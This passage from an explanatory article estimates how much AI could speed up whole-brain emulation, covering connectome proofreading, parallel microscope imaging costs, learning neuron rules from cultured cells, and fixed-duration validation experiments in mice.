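AI helps most with data analysis. In the Wellcome estimate, software tracing and proofreading take 12 of the 17 years. If AI did both instantly, the mouse connectome would still take five years to image, so the project would be 3.4 times faster. Any further speedup would require more or faster microscopes.

AI could also get more out of existing recordings. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5% of neuroscience data is public, and laboratories store it in many incompatible formats. AI agents could do the tedious work of cleaning and combining these data at little cost. But most recordings cover small parts of a brain, so this would help modellers more with estimating the properties of cell types than with reproducing a whole brain's activity.

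Schons doubts that such gains will add up to much. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take. Much of the knowledge is also practical and takes years in the laboratory to learn.

According to the memo, the physical steps remain, but money can make them run in parallel. Imaging a human brain in one year would take 16,000 of the faster expansion microscopes, 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers and $1 billion to $2 billion in microscope components. Finishing in three months would take four times as much of each. Several steps would still have to happen in sequence, including a few weeks of chemical preparation and at least one complete mouse emulation to test the method, since a failed scan would destroy the human brain for nothing. The memo's estimate for the total is six months if everything works the first time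 and, more realistically, over a year.

This schedule is short because it avoids recording whole brains. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and measure how their molecules and responses change. AI would use these data to learn general rules for how each type of neuron behaves and how its synapses change with use, then apply the rules to the scanned brain. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary. The memo also suggests deriving the rules from simulations of molecules, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

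Neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain, though, a limitation noted in the memo. The rules for learning are the most doubtful part. To measure them directly, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in a living animal for days or weeks, but mapping synapses destroys the tissue, so each one can be imaged only once. AI might find indirect ways to work out the rules, for example by comparing the brains of many animals with different training. It would then have to separate the effects of training from earlier differences between the animals.

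Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. A fast computer could simulate a month of a mouse's life in an hour, but researchers have to wait a month to find out whether a real mouse forgets as much in that time as the emulation predicts. Testing hundreds of mice at once improves the statistics but doesn't shorten the experiment. If the emulation is wrong, researchers have to change the model and, unless the old data are enough to test the new version, wait again.
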